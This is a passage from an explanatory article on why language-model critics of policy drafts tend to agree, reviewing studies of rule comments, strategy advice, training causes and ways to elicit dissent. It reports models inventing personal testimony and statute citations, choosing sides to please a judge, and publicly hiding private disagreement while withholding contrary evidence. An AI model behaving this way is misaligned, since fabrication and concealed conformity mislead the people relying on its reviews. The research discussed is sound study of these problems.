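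The study also did not compare the models' claims with one another, so it cannot show how much a panel of them would miss. Together, the five models would miss roughly 12% of the human claims if each overlooked claims independently, and about 60% if they all overlooked the same ones. The researchers have published the models' claims and the judgements on them, so anyone could work out where the panel falls between these figures.

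### Many adjustments, few outright objections

People concentrate on the parts of a rule that affect them. Together, the commenters on a rule addressed 46% of its provisions on average, and half of the provisions that drew any comment drew no more than two. The models addressed 78 to 99%. For most models, people had also commented on close to 46% of the provisions the model chose, which is what picking provisions at random would give. GPT-5-mini wrote about as many claims for a rule that had drawn three human claims as for one that had drawn thousands.

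The prompt encouraged this by listing the provisions by number and asking for as many distinct claims as real commenters would submit. Still, a drafter who gives critics a plan chapter by chapter can expect something similar, with a few remarks on each chapter and little sign of which matters most.

For GPT-5-mini, the researchers also compared the requests and types of argument in the claims. The table shows percentages of claims and omits two minor kinds of request.

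| | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| *Request* | | |
| Change the provision | 85.9 | 43.8 |
| Oppose it outright | 5.1 | 30.4 |
| Support it | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| *Argument* | | |
| Procedural | 60.3 | 15.7 |
| Technical | 16.9 | 22.1 |
| Legal | 12.4 | 16.2 |
| Economic | 5.1 | 13.6 |
| Normative | 4.5 | 26.6 |
| Personal experience | 0.8 | 5.8 |

A procedural argument might be that a provision is unclear or doesn't have enough detail to carry out. A normative argument appeals to values such as fairness or a duty to protect nature. For the water plan, a procedural critic would ask the city to define how it will average demand over three years. A resident might make the normative objection that the city shouldn't sell public land at all, which a clearer definition wouldn't address.

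Several features of the test made the models more likely than the human commenters to propose changes instead of rejecting a rule. The prompt required a concrete point about a specific provision, which is easier to make by proposing a change than by rejecting the whole rule. The models received summaries of the provisions without the agency's reasons, whereas people could read those reasons and attack them. People who write to an agency are also more likely than most to be angry. Separately, nobody had yet checked by hand the labels that sorted claims by request and argument.

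These features could account for some of the sixfold gap in outright opposition, but probably not all of it. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that the legal language of a proposed rule leads a model to write more like lawyers and officials. If they are right, a plan written in bureaucratic prose would get more bureaucratic criticism than the same plan in ordinary English, and a drafter could test this by submitting both versions to a model.

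### Whose side the models took

When a model and a person made a point about the same thing, they either agreed or took opposite sides. The researchers calculated the share of agreement for each group of commenters:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{same}}{\text{same} + \text{opposing}}.$$

Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions, and four agreed most with government bodies, which include state and local agencies commenting on federal rules. GPT-4o-mini agreed with government bodies 68% of the time and with unions 38%. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which agreed most with industry (68%) and least with unions (61%). Overall, the models agreed with people 43 to 66% of the time, while people agreed with one another 75% of the time.

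Human commenters also agreed with unions less often than with other groups, so the models' result for unions may not be a bias against workers. When the researchers compared claims from different rulemakings at the same agency, people's claims agreed with unions' claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23 to 36% of the time. They conclude that the models take the side of the median commenter, who does not make the unions' demands about safety. About three-quarters of unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims, and this difference in subject explains about half of the gap in agreement. Still, other commenters' disagreement with unions is little help to a drafter who wants to know what unions would say.

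The verdicts behind these figures are also unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini judged that two claims were opposed, four other judges agreed only 18 to 33% of the time and mostly called the claims related instead. Two of the judges scored all the pairs and still found the lowest agreement with unions, so the ranking of the groups is more reliable than the percentages.

Apart from which side the models took, the researchers checked whether the human claims that the models matched came disproportionately from some groups. They did not. Pooled across the runs, each group's share was within about 4% of what chance matching would produce, and the models missed most of what every group said, in roughly equal proportion. The study therefore overstates its findings when it concludes that models typically make the points of government and industry and rarely those of unions or individuals.

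### Writing as a union or a citizen

A drafter might try to fix this by telling a critic whom to speak for. The researchers ran each model seven more times on every rule, once each as a company, a union, an advocacy group, an expert body, a government agency, a law firm and an ordinary citizen. Each prompt described the group's usual concerns, such as worker safety and job protection for the union.

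Pooling the seven sets of claims raised recall by 12 to 27 points, mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims. Precision changed by at most 2.2 points. A model writing as a union was hardly more likely to make the points unions had made than a model writing as somebody else, but the persona changed which side the model took. GPT-5 agreed with unions' claims 76% of the time when writing as a government agency and 51% when writing as a citizen.

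The models also invented evidence when writing as personas. Asked for first-person experience in a comment on a renewable fuel rule, GPT-5-mini wrote as a citizen from a farming town whose biodiesel plant had cut its shifts: "I saw friends and cousins pick up second jobs or leave town." An agency may give weight to real testimony of this kind because the witness was there, but in a review of a plan the invented version is useful only as a hint about whom to ask.

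Giving GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other rules raised its precision from 18.1% to 24.7%, compared with 20.3% for the personas. In a side experiment, a prompt to cite the law raised the share of claims that cited a statute from 1.0% to 85.8%, compared with 15.9% for people's claims. The researchers think that many of the citations produced with this prompt were made up. With retrieved facts to draw on, the share of claims that cited a statute was 26.4%.

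### The same strategy for almost every company

Unlike DOCKET, a study of business advice shows directly that several leading models make the same recommendations. In the study, published in Harvard Business Review in March 2026, Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina had models choose between two strategies for a company. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that they tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in about 15,000 simulations.

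There were seven choices, which the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists:

- explore new business or exploit what the company already does
- centralise or decentralise
- plan for the short term or the long term
- compete or collaborate
- change radically or step by step
- offer something distinctive or compete on low cost
- use technology to replace workers or to help them

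On most of these choices, the models consistently gave the same answer. They chose distinctive products over low cost, and helping workers over replacing them. They favoured the long term even when the company's survival might depend on short-term measures. They differed notably only on whether to explore or exploit, with ChatGPT leaning towards exploring and others towards exploiting.

The researchers varied the company, from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the prompt, which sometimes asked for arguments on both sides. Neither change affected the preferences much, and detailed descriptions of the company reduced them only modestly.

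If seven models recommend the long-term option for nearly every company, their agreement is hardly evidence about any particular company. The same is true of an objection that a critic would raise against any draft. On the water plan, all seven might well advise keeping the reservoir site, and the council could mistake this for seven assessments of its own supply and demand.

The study does not show that the advice was bad. Planning for the long term may be right for most companies, and describing a firm as a start-up may not give enough information to justify a different answer. The stronger complaint is that the models kept their preference when a firm's survival was at stake. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, compares the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". Giving real junior consultants the same questions would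 test that comparison. If they chose the same strategies just as often, the models would be reproducing a human fashion, though a whole panel of models would share it.

### Whether an either-or choice resembles drafting

Drafters seldom ask a critic to pick one of two words, and the form of a question can change the answer. A review of earlier work in *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, finds that forced choices systematically alter models' answers, though researchers dispute the direction. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied choices with no clear winner, such as what to name a child. The models had strong, repeatable preferences, but changing how they had to express a preference could make some of these appear or disappear.

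The names of the options may explain part of the shared strategy. "Augmentation" sounds better than "automation", and "differentiation" better than "commodification", regardless of which suits the company. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models repeatedly chose among options and had to learn from experience which gave the highest reward. The paper reports that when the labels were neutral letters and numbers, the models tried the options about as sensibly as a standard algorithm. When the names implied a ranking, the models tended to stick to the favoured option, and names that merely sounded positive had a similar but weaker effect.

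Policy drafts often use loaded names for decisions. A water plan could call the same decision "protecting the reservoir site" or "blocking 2,000 homes". To get a critic's view of the decision, a drafter can describe both options in plain terms, label them A and B, and see whether the critic's recommendation changes.

Models do not always share preferences, either. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) asked nine open-weight models about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's preferences were consistent, but the models agreed little with one another, and their preferences depended more on the choice of model than on the wording of the prompt. One possible reason for the contrast is that management writing has a fashionable side in most of these debates, while writing about restaurants does not. Policy writing is probably closer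 to management writing, since few strategies include arguments for short-term thinking.

When the models in the strategy study could answer freely, they often recommended doing both things at once. Such answers are closer to drafting, and they resemble GPT-5-mini's habit of proposing changes to a rule without opposing or supporting it. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary treats this hybrid advice as a warning sign and suggests analysing the risks and benefits of each option separately. A mixture is often reasonable in public policy, such as keeping the reservoir site for ten years and then reviewing it. But the city can't build a reservoir and 2,000 homes on the same land, so the council must eventually choose between them, and a critic that recommends both doesn't help it choose.

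A more realistic test would give each critic two complete versions of a plan whose facts support opposite decisions. The city would have 5 million litres a day to spare in the final year in one version and 60 million in the other. A critic that recommends keeping the site in both versions is generally biased toward caution, and the council can ignore its advice on this point.

### What counts as reasonable

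Plans also contain many numbers that depend on judgement, such as how long a household should wait for a repair. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* tests models on similar numbers from law. American courts often ask whether conduct was "reasonable" without defining the word, so researchers at Duke University asked people and models to give a number for 25 examples. About half of the 500 people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal amount. Twenty-six models from six developers estimated the reasonable amount, 20 times each.

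The models' typical answers generally fell within the range of people's answers, but on many questions they varied significantly less than people's did. Nearly all the models said landlords should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, and at least half of all their answers set the price of a demonstration permit at exactly $50. But on how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the models' answers varied far more than people's.

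Some of the typical answers also differed in a consistent direction:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days in detention before deportation | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

The researchers see a lean towards government and corporations, which fits the weaker pattern in DOCKET, but they call it preliminary because they did not design the questions to detect it. The models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, may instead have recalled existing rules, such as the 90 days American law gives the government to deport someone after a final order. The researchers had told the models to answer without reasoning, which would make them more likely to give a remembered number.

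Recalling the current rule helps a critic check whether a draft complies with the law, but it helps less when the draft proposes to change the rule. A critic that treats the present figure as the reasonable one will find fault with any departure from it. If the water plan allowed emergency cuts to household supply, the council would have to decide how many days of cuts in a decade residents should accept. Several models might all give the same figure because it is the industry standard, while residents would probably give many different ones, depending on whether they live on the top floor, run a laundry or look after somebody who is ill.

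## Where the similarity between models comes from

Five critics might all advise that a city should cut off household water for no more than three days in a decade. They may have learned the figure from the same documents, picked it up from another model's answers during training, or reached it because it is right. A drafter should respond differently in each case. If the critics learned it from the same documents, a critic with different training might help. If the figure is right, replacing a critic with a more unusual model would make the panel worse. The possible causes are easiest to follow in the order in which developers build a model.

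### Pretraining text and the training objective

Developers of leading models rarely publish their pretraining text, but they all draw heavily on the public web. If training on overlapping text makes models alike, their shared preferences should exist before post-training and survive different kinds of it.

The training objective determines what a model does with the text. Suppose that $p(w)$ is how often the word $w$ comes next in a given context, and $q(w)$ is the probability the model gives it. Pretraining minimises the average loss

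$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. If writers compared time to a river in 40% of their metaphors, a perfectly trained model would do so 40% of the time. Models that learn from similar text should therefore give a similar spread of answers. But the objective doesn't make a popular answer more popular than it was in the text, so it cannot by itself explain a model that chooses the river nine times in ten.

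Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested how far pretraining determines later behaviour. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained copies of each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as whether a model allocated more money after the question mentioned the figure 74%. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 on a measure that is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate. Grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014.

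Even the best of these groupings was loose. T5 and OLMo also have different architectures, so their pretraining text may not be the only reason they differed. Itzhak and colleagues did not vary how much text two models shared, so they did not test the effect of overlap directly.

### Whether instruction tuning creates similarity or reveals it

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn their repetitive habits in pretraining and that post-training mostly brings them out. They tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families whose developers publish a version after each stage of post-training: instruction tuning on example replies, preference training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each version answered each of the 100 requests from the Artificial Hivemind study 50 times. The table gives the average embedding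 similarity between a version's own answers.

| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that similarity is already high after instruction tuning. This is clearer for OLMo than for Tülu. Before preference training, the Tülu models had about the same similarity scores as answers that expressed different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison. Comparing the scores is rough because they depend on the embedding model, but it suggests that preference training caused much of the increase in similarity in the Tülu models.

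To find out what instruction tuning can teach, Fortier and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The model still developed favourites, such as time as a river, which made up 39% of its answers on average. The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic. When they added the model's favourite, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When they added its sixth most common choice, that choice reached only 1 to 12%. The model did not pick up implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

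Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but cannot introduce one. Their follow-up weakens the second claim, because the sandwich metaphor for time did take hold once the training data included five to seven copies, well under 1% of the examples. They ran this test only for time. Even a metaphor that failed to take hold could make the usual one less common. When they trained the whole model instead of a small add-on, one cupcake metaphor for nostalgia reduced the usual photograph metaphor by 47 points, to 32% of answers.

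Fortier and colleagues also gave three pretrained models the start of a metaphor to complete. Plain prompts produced varied answers, but adding "Sure! Happy to help." at the front, as a chatbot might, narrowed them sharply. Llama 3.1 then compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but their most common metaphors for nostalgia and hope differed. This is the study's most direct evidence that models from different developers share preferences before post-training, though it covers only five topics.

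The test by Fortier and colleagues does not show that the preferences came from human writing. The web now contains a lot of text by chatbots, so a pretrained model may have learned how a helpful assistant writes from another company's assistant. Repeating the test on models trained only on text from before 2022 would separate the two explanations. They did not analyse the pretraining text beyond a preliminary check, which found that phrase frequency alone could not predict the favourites.

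### Preference training and the range of concepts

An earlier study appears to attribute the similarity to a later stage of training. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared pairs of models that differed mainly in that one had also gone through preference training. In one test, each model played 150 people and named the colour it associated with each of 199 words. The study measured how far the variation between these simulated people exceeded the variation within each one. Preference training generally reduced this measure, and also reduced variety when models judged which animals or politicians were most alike. Google's Gemma models were an exception in some conditions.

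The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Murthy and colleagues count an instruction-tuned model as "non-aligned", while Fortier and colleagues treat instruction tuning as the first stage of alignment. Both find some further narrowing after instruction tuning. In the colour test, people scored 15.8 and no model came close, while preference training lowered the models' score by about 0.5. Most of the gap between models and people therefore existed before preference training. Murthy and colleagues can't tell whether it came from pretraining or instruction tuning, because their one purely pretrained model gave too many invalid answers to include.

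Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, challenge the idea that tuning only reveals what is already in the pretrained model. They took different versions of one pretrained Olmo 3 model and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied, across 15 kinds of task. The Think version learned from 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the instruction-tuned Think model and then learned from replies by a wider set of models. The RL-Zero version skipped instruction and preference training. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

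| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Using replies from a wider set of models restored much of the variety, which suggests that instruction tuning does more than reveal old preferences. But the Think and Instruct versions ended with nearly the same variety, so better instruction data may delay the loss without preventing it. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57 to 64% of the narrowing remained on maths problems and less than 10% on one coding test. They could not make this correction for questions about contested values, where the Think version lost 78% of its variety.

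A model's stances on political questions seem to depend heavily on its instruction data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets and asked them about topics such as immigration and climate change. One dataset, made up of conversations with GPT-3.5, raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. The other, made up of short tasks, left that share almost unchanged but made the model 15 points more likely to support immigration. Qwen models moved in similar directions. Common preference data usually changed these stances less, because the preferred and rejected replies expressed nearly the same values.

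Two developers with different pretraining text could still produce critics with the same political habits if they used the same instruction data. A critic that responds to every dispute with neutrality may have learned this from GPT-3.5, as Bhatia and colleagues suspect theirs did. The causes also differ by trait. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that most pretrained models rarely follow cues such as a user's stated opinion, and that the tendency to follow them comes largely from later training.

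### Learning from rivals' answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, which may help explain why models from the same developer share somewhat more errors. It could also make rival developers' models more alike. A student model learns to reproduce its teacher's replies, so if the teacher lists the same three risks in every infrastructure plan, the student will learn to list them too. If distillation is an important cause of similarity, knowing which models were trained on which others' outputs should predict similarity better than knowing their company or country.

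Olmo 3 is a well-documented example of a model trained on other models' replies, which came from Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and several OpenAI models. Karouzos and colleagues showed that the version with only two teachers lost variety fastest, but they measured how similar its answers were to one another, not to the teachers' answers.

Other cases rest on accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese companies now combine synthetic data (training text written by models) with preference training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. American companies may also train on text from Chinese models. Tom's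 Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for Inkling.

Inkling was one of the three models on the mixed-family panels in Qian's debates. If the claims about Moonshot and Inkling are both right, some of Claude's habits could have reached Inkling through Kimi, although nobody has shown that they did. A drafter who picks critics by company name would miss this connection. The flow of data may be shrinking, since Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences cut the amount that distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

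A teacher model can sometimes pass a trait to a student model through data unrelated to that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a favourite animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a student on them, and the student came to prefer the same animal. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student started from different models.

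Later studies disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole student instead of a small add-on (the technique called LoRA). It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the introductory instructions it had seen in training, but in 12.9% without them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

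Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, and also when they trained a whole student. The transfer was far weaker across models. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. Between models with different architectures, 14% of students did, and the typical gain was 2.5 points. Transfer across models was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, but a company with only a rival's replies doesn't have those probabilities.

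Subliminal learning is a poor explanation for why critics frame a policy alike. A student model can copy its teacher's framings without any hidden signal, because they appear in plain words in the teacher's replies.

### Agreement because the models are right

All of these causes would make agreement a sign of common training. Able models might instead agree because they are learning about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this explanation in 2024, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. A representation is the list of numbers a model computes internally for a text or an image. According to the hypothesis, as models grow, their representations become more alike and approach a common statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from pictures.

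In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some scores used to measure similarity between models rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises the score expected by chance. They also have more layers, which gives more chances for a high score because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling which input in one model was paired with which in the other. After they corrected for chance, similarity between whole representations largely stopped growing with model size.

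The two models still agreed about neighbours, meaning the other items each model placed closest to a given item. If there are $n$ items and each has $k$ neighbours, unrelated models share a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of them by chance, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the best match between layers can itself remove a real trend, so wider convergence remains an open question.

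Even strong convergence would not show that models are converging on the truth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models come to share a statistical model of whatever produced their data. A language model's data is largely human writing, including its errors and fashions. Two models may both represent reservoirs and droughts as closely related and still disagree about whether to build a reservoir.

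Several observations could separate truth from shared bias:

| Observation | If able models approach the truth | If they share a bias |
|---|---|---|
| The mistakes that remain as accuracy rises | No more alike than accuracy explains | Increasingly alike |
| Models trained on separate collections of text | Still agree | Agree less |
| Good new evidence against the usual view | All move towards it | Keep the usual view |
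| Forecasts on which all models agree | Come true as often as the models expect | Fail together |

The evidence on mistakes favours shared bias. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy, and convergence on the truth cannot explain why two models give the same wrong answer. In a related result, Karouzos and colleagues found that on questions designed around popular misconceptions, taking the most common of a model's 16 answers lowered accuracy for every model they tested. Shared bias and convergence on the truth can still both contribute, since two models may both be right on 90% of questions and make mostly the same errors on the rest. A drafter therefore needs to know whether the plan raises questions that models tend to get right or ones they tend to get wrong.

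Comparing models trained on separate collections of text would give a cleaner test. Tang and colleagues used small OLMo models that differ only in their pretraining text, but tested only for traits such as favourite animals. Researchers could ask the same models for metaphors or stances on immigration. However, models that small could not write a useful review of a pension plan, and training large ones on separate text would be expensive.

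Policy questions make all four tests harder. They have no answer key, so nobody can count shared mistakes. Separate text is hard to find, because planners in different countries read one another's reports and hire the same consultants. For some questions, the usual answer is partly right because it is usual. If nearly every landlord gives 24 hours' notice, tenants come to expect it, so a model that calls 24 hours reasonable has learned what tenants expect as well as a convention.

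One plan provides too few forecasts to judge the critics, even once the outcomes are known. Suppose all five critics put the chance of a water shortage at 30% and advise keeping the reservoir site. If no shortage comes, their estimate may still have been right, because it implied a 70% chance of no shortage. The city would need dozens of comparable plans to tell a good estimate from a shared tendency toward caution.

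## Ways of getting critics to disagree in substance

A drafter can choose and instruct critics in ways that make real disagreement more likely. This is more practical than waiting for dozens of plans to play out to learn whether the critics share a bias. Managers faced this problem long before language models, and researchers have tested managers' remedies on people.

### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

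In devil's advocacy, one member of a group attacks the plan that the others favour. In dialectical inquiry, some members also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. For the water plan, a devil's advocate would attack the forecast that demand will fall by 0.5% a year. Dialectical inquiry would need a complete second plan that assumes 0.3% and keeps the reservoir site.

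Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that past research found both methods better than giving a group an expert's advice. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) offer an explanation in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did alone, while groups that sought consensus did not. Conflict seems to have drawn out what the members already knew. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed middle managers over time and again found better decisions under both methods, with no difference between the two. However, the managers accepted these decisions less readily, which matters if the same people have to carry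 them out.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if a dissenter is only playing a part, in an experiment she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Each participant favoured low compensation in a case and learned that two other people agreed. A third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants heard that the dissenter believed them, and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view, while sincere dissent prompted them to think in new directions.

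*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with devil's advocates whose real opinion matched the assigned one, contradicted it or was unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all of them, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

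Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found the same ranking when they put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, some of which disagreed from the start. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when they combined real disagreement with a devil's advocate.

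### Whether an instructed model can dissent sincerely

A model told to attack a plan is playing devil's advocate. In the survey debates, hostile instructions changed what models wrote far more than which option they chose. This hardly matters for catching errors, because a judge can check an objection, such as a complaint that the leak repairs appear twice, whatever the critic would have recommended.

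Whether people believe a critic is sincere may matter more when the aim is to widen the range of views. In Nemeth's first experiment, only the participants' belief about the dissenter differed, so that belief caused the difference in their thinking. Council members who commission an attack on their own plan may likewise spend their time thinking of replies and come away more confident in it. This is an inference from experiments in which people thought they were hearing from other people, and it may not hold for text that everyone knows a model wrote.

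In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion to four models, five times each and then in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording, and treated that answer as the model's belief. In debates on these questions, a model was more persuasive when it argued for its own answer. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that one model had written for both sides, it rated the arguments against that model's own answer more highly, especially for clarity and relevance.

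People asked to play devil's advocate often argue weakly for views they don't hold, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). The ratings suggest that models have less of this problem. But when the models in the study by Carro and colleagues could choose a side, they tended to choose the one they expected the judge to like.

Before assigning any roles or revealing anyone's preference, a drafter can ask each model whether a city should keep or release a reservoir site. If one model would keep it and the rest would release it, that model is the natural critic of a plan to release it. If they all give the same answer, any model that argues the other side will be doing so only because it was told to, and the drafter should look elsewhere for sincere opponents.

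### Mixing developers or asking the best model again

Critics from several developers ought to disagree more than copies of one model. Tillmann (2025) noted in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* that mixing model families was the main source of improvement in some papers. Later tests are less favourable to mixing, and their results depend heavily on what the mixture is compared with.

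*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. However, its test of a mixture of three small models compared the mixture with the average of the three working alone. A user who knows which model is best would need a comparison with that model instead.

In a mixture of agents, several models answer a request and another model merges their answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) compared this with merging several answers from the best model alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a system's answers beat a reference model's, the best model won 53.1% of the time on its own and the other five won between 25.4% and 43.9%. Merging answers from different models won 59.1%, but merging several answers from the best model won 65.7%.

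*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the benefit depends heavily on the models being equally good. Across all 455 possible panels of three drawn from 15 models, the majority vote on a difficult multiple-choice test scored on average 10 points below the panel's best member, because weaker members outvoted it. Chen then compared several answers from the best model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model, and the mixture scored about 2.7 points higher. On maths problems the advantage fell to 2 points and could have been due to chance.

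Debate adds little to a mixed panel. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their initial wrong majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. The mixed teams still scored a point lower than a vote over the same number of separate answers from the same models. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that mixed teams only occasionally beat the best single-model team.

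These tests mostly score a single final answer, whereas a drafter wants a list of faults. Song's experiment with planted errors is closer to what a drafter needs. Two Claude reviews of the same document shared 52.2% of their findings, while a Claude review and one by another developer's model shared 37 to 46%, so a different model did find somewhat different errors. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, scored no better than a second review by Claude, so the second model still has to be about as able as the first.

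Two models can also disagree often without either being better at spotting faults. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten recent models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Four Claude models and three Chinese ones accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code, while three OpenAI models rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. When the researchers paired a wrong version with a correct one, every reviewer told them apart in fewer than one pair in five. A lenient critic and a strict one would therefore disagree often, mostly because they have different thresholds for complaining. A drafter can detect this by giving both critics a sound document as well as a faulty one.

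### Reviewing alone before reading the others

Once critics read one another's reviews, their ideas become more alike, even if the critics come from different developers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gave two sets of creative tasks to five models from five families and compared their separate answers with their answers after debate. Debate raised quality scores from 79.2 to 85.6 on one set and from 78.8 to 84.1 on the other, but diversity fell from 3.41 to 3.29 and from 2.89 to 2.63. This is another reason to save each critic's own review before any exchange. Exchange seems useful mainly for improving objections that already exist.

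Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, explain how discussion can bury a correct minority. In each round they recorded a model's public answer and, in a separate query that promised to show the answer to nobody, its private one. Sometimes a model that privately disagreed with the majority publicly went along with it. Let $c$ be how often this happens, $a$ how often the private answer then changes too, and $\gamma$ the net rate at which openly stated disagreement leads models to the right answer. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of models that are privately right by

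$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The minority grows if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which happens when

$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the critical rate of hiding disagreement is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 16% a round if models hide their disagreement 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they hide it 70% of the time.

In tests with nine models, discussion helped less as this margin worsened. Models told to answer honestly hid their disagreement less and gained more from discussion. Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they adopted the majority's view so readily that they stayed above the critical rate under every instruction. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold contrary evidence.

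A critic that writes its review alone has no majority to follow. If the critics then exchange views, the drafter can ask each one again in private and compare that answer with its first review and its public position.

### Giving each critic different evidence

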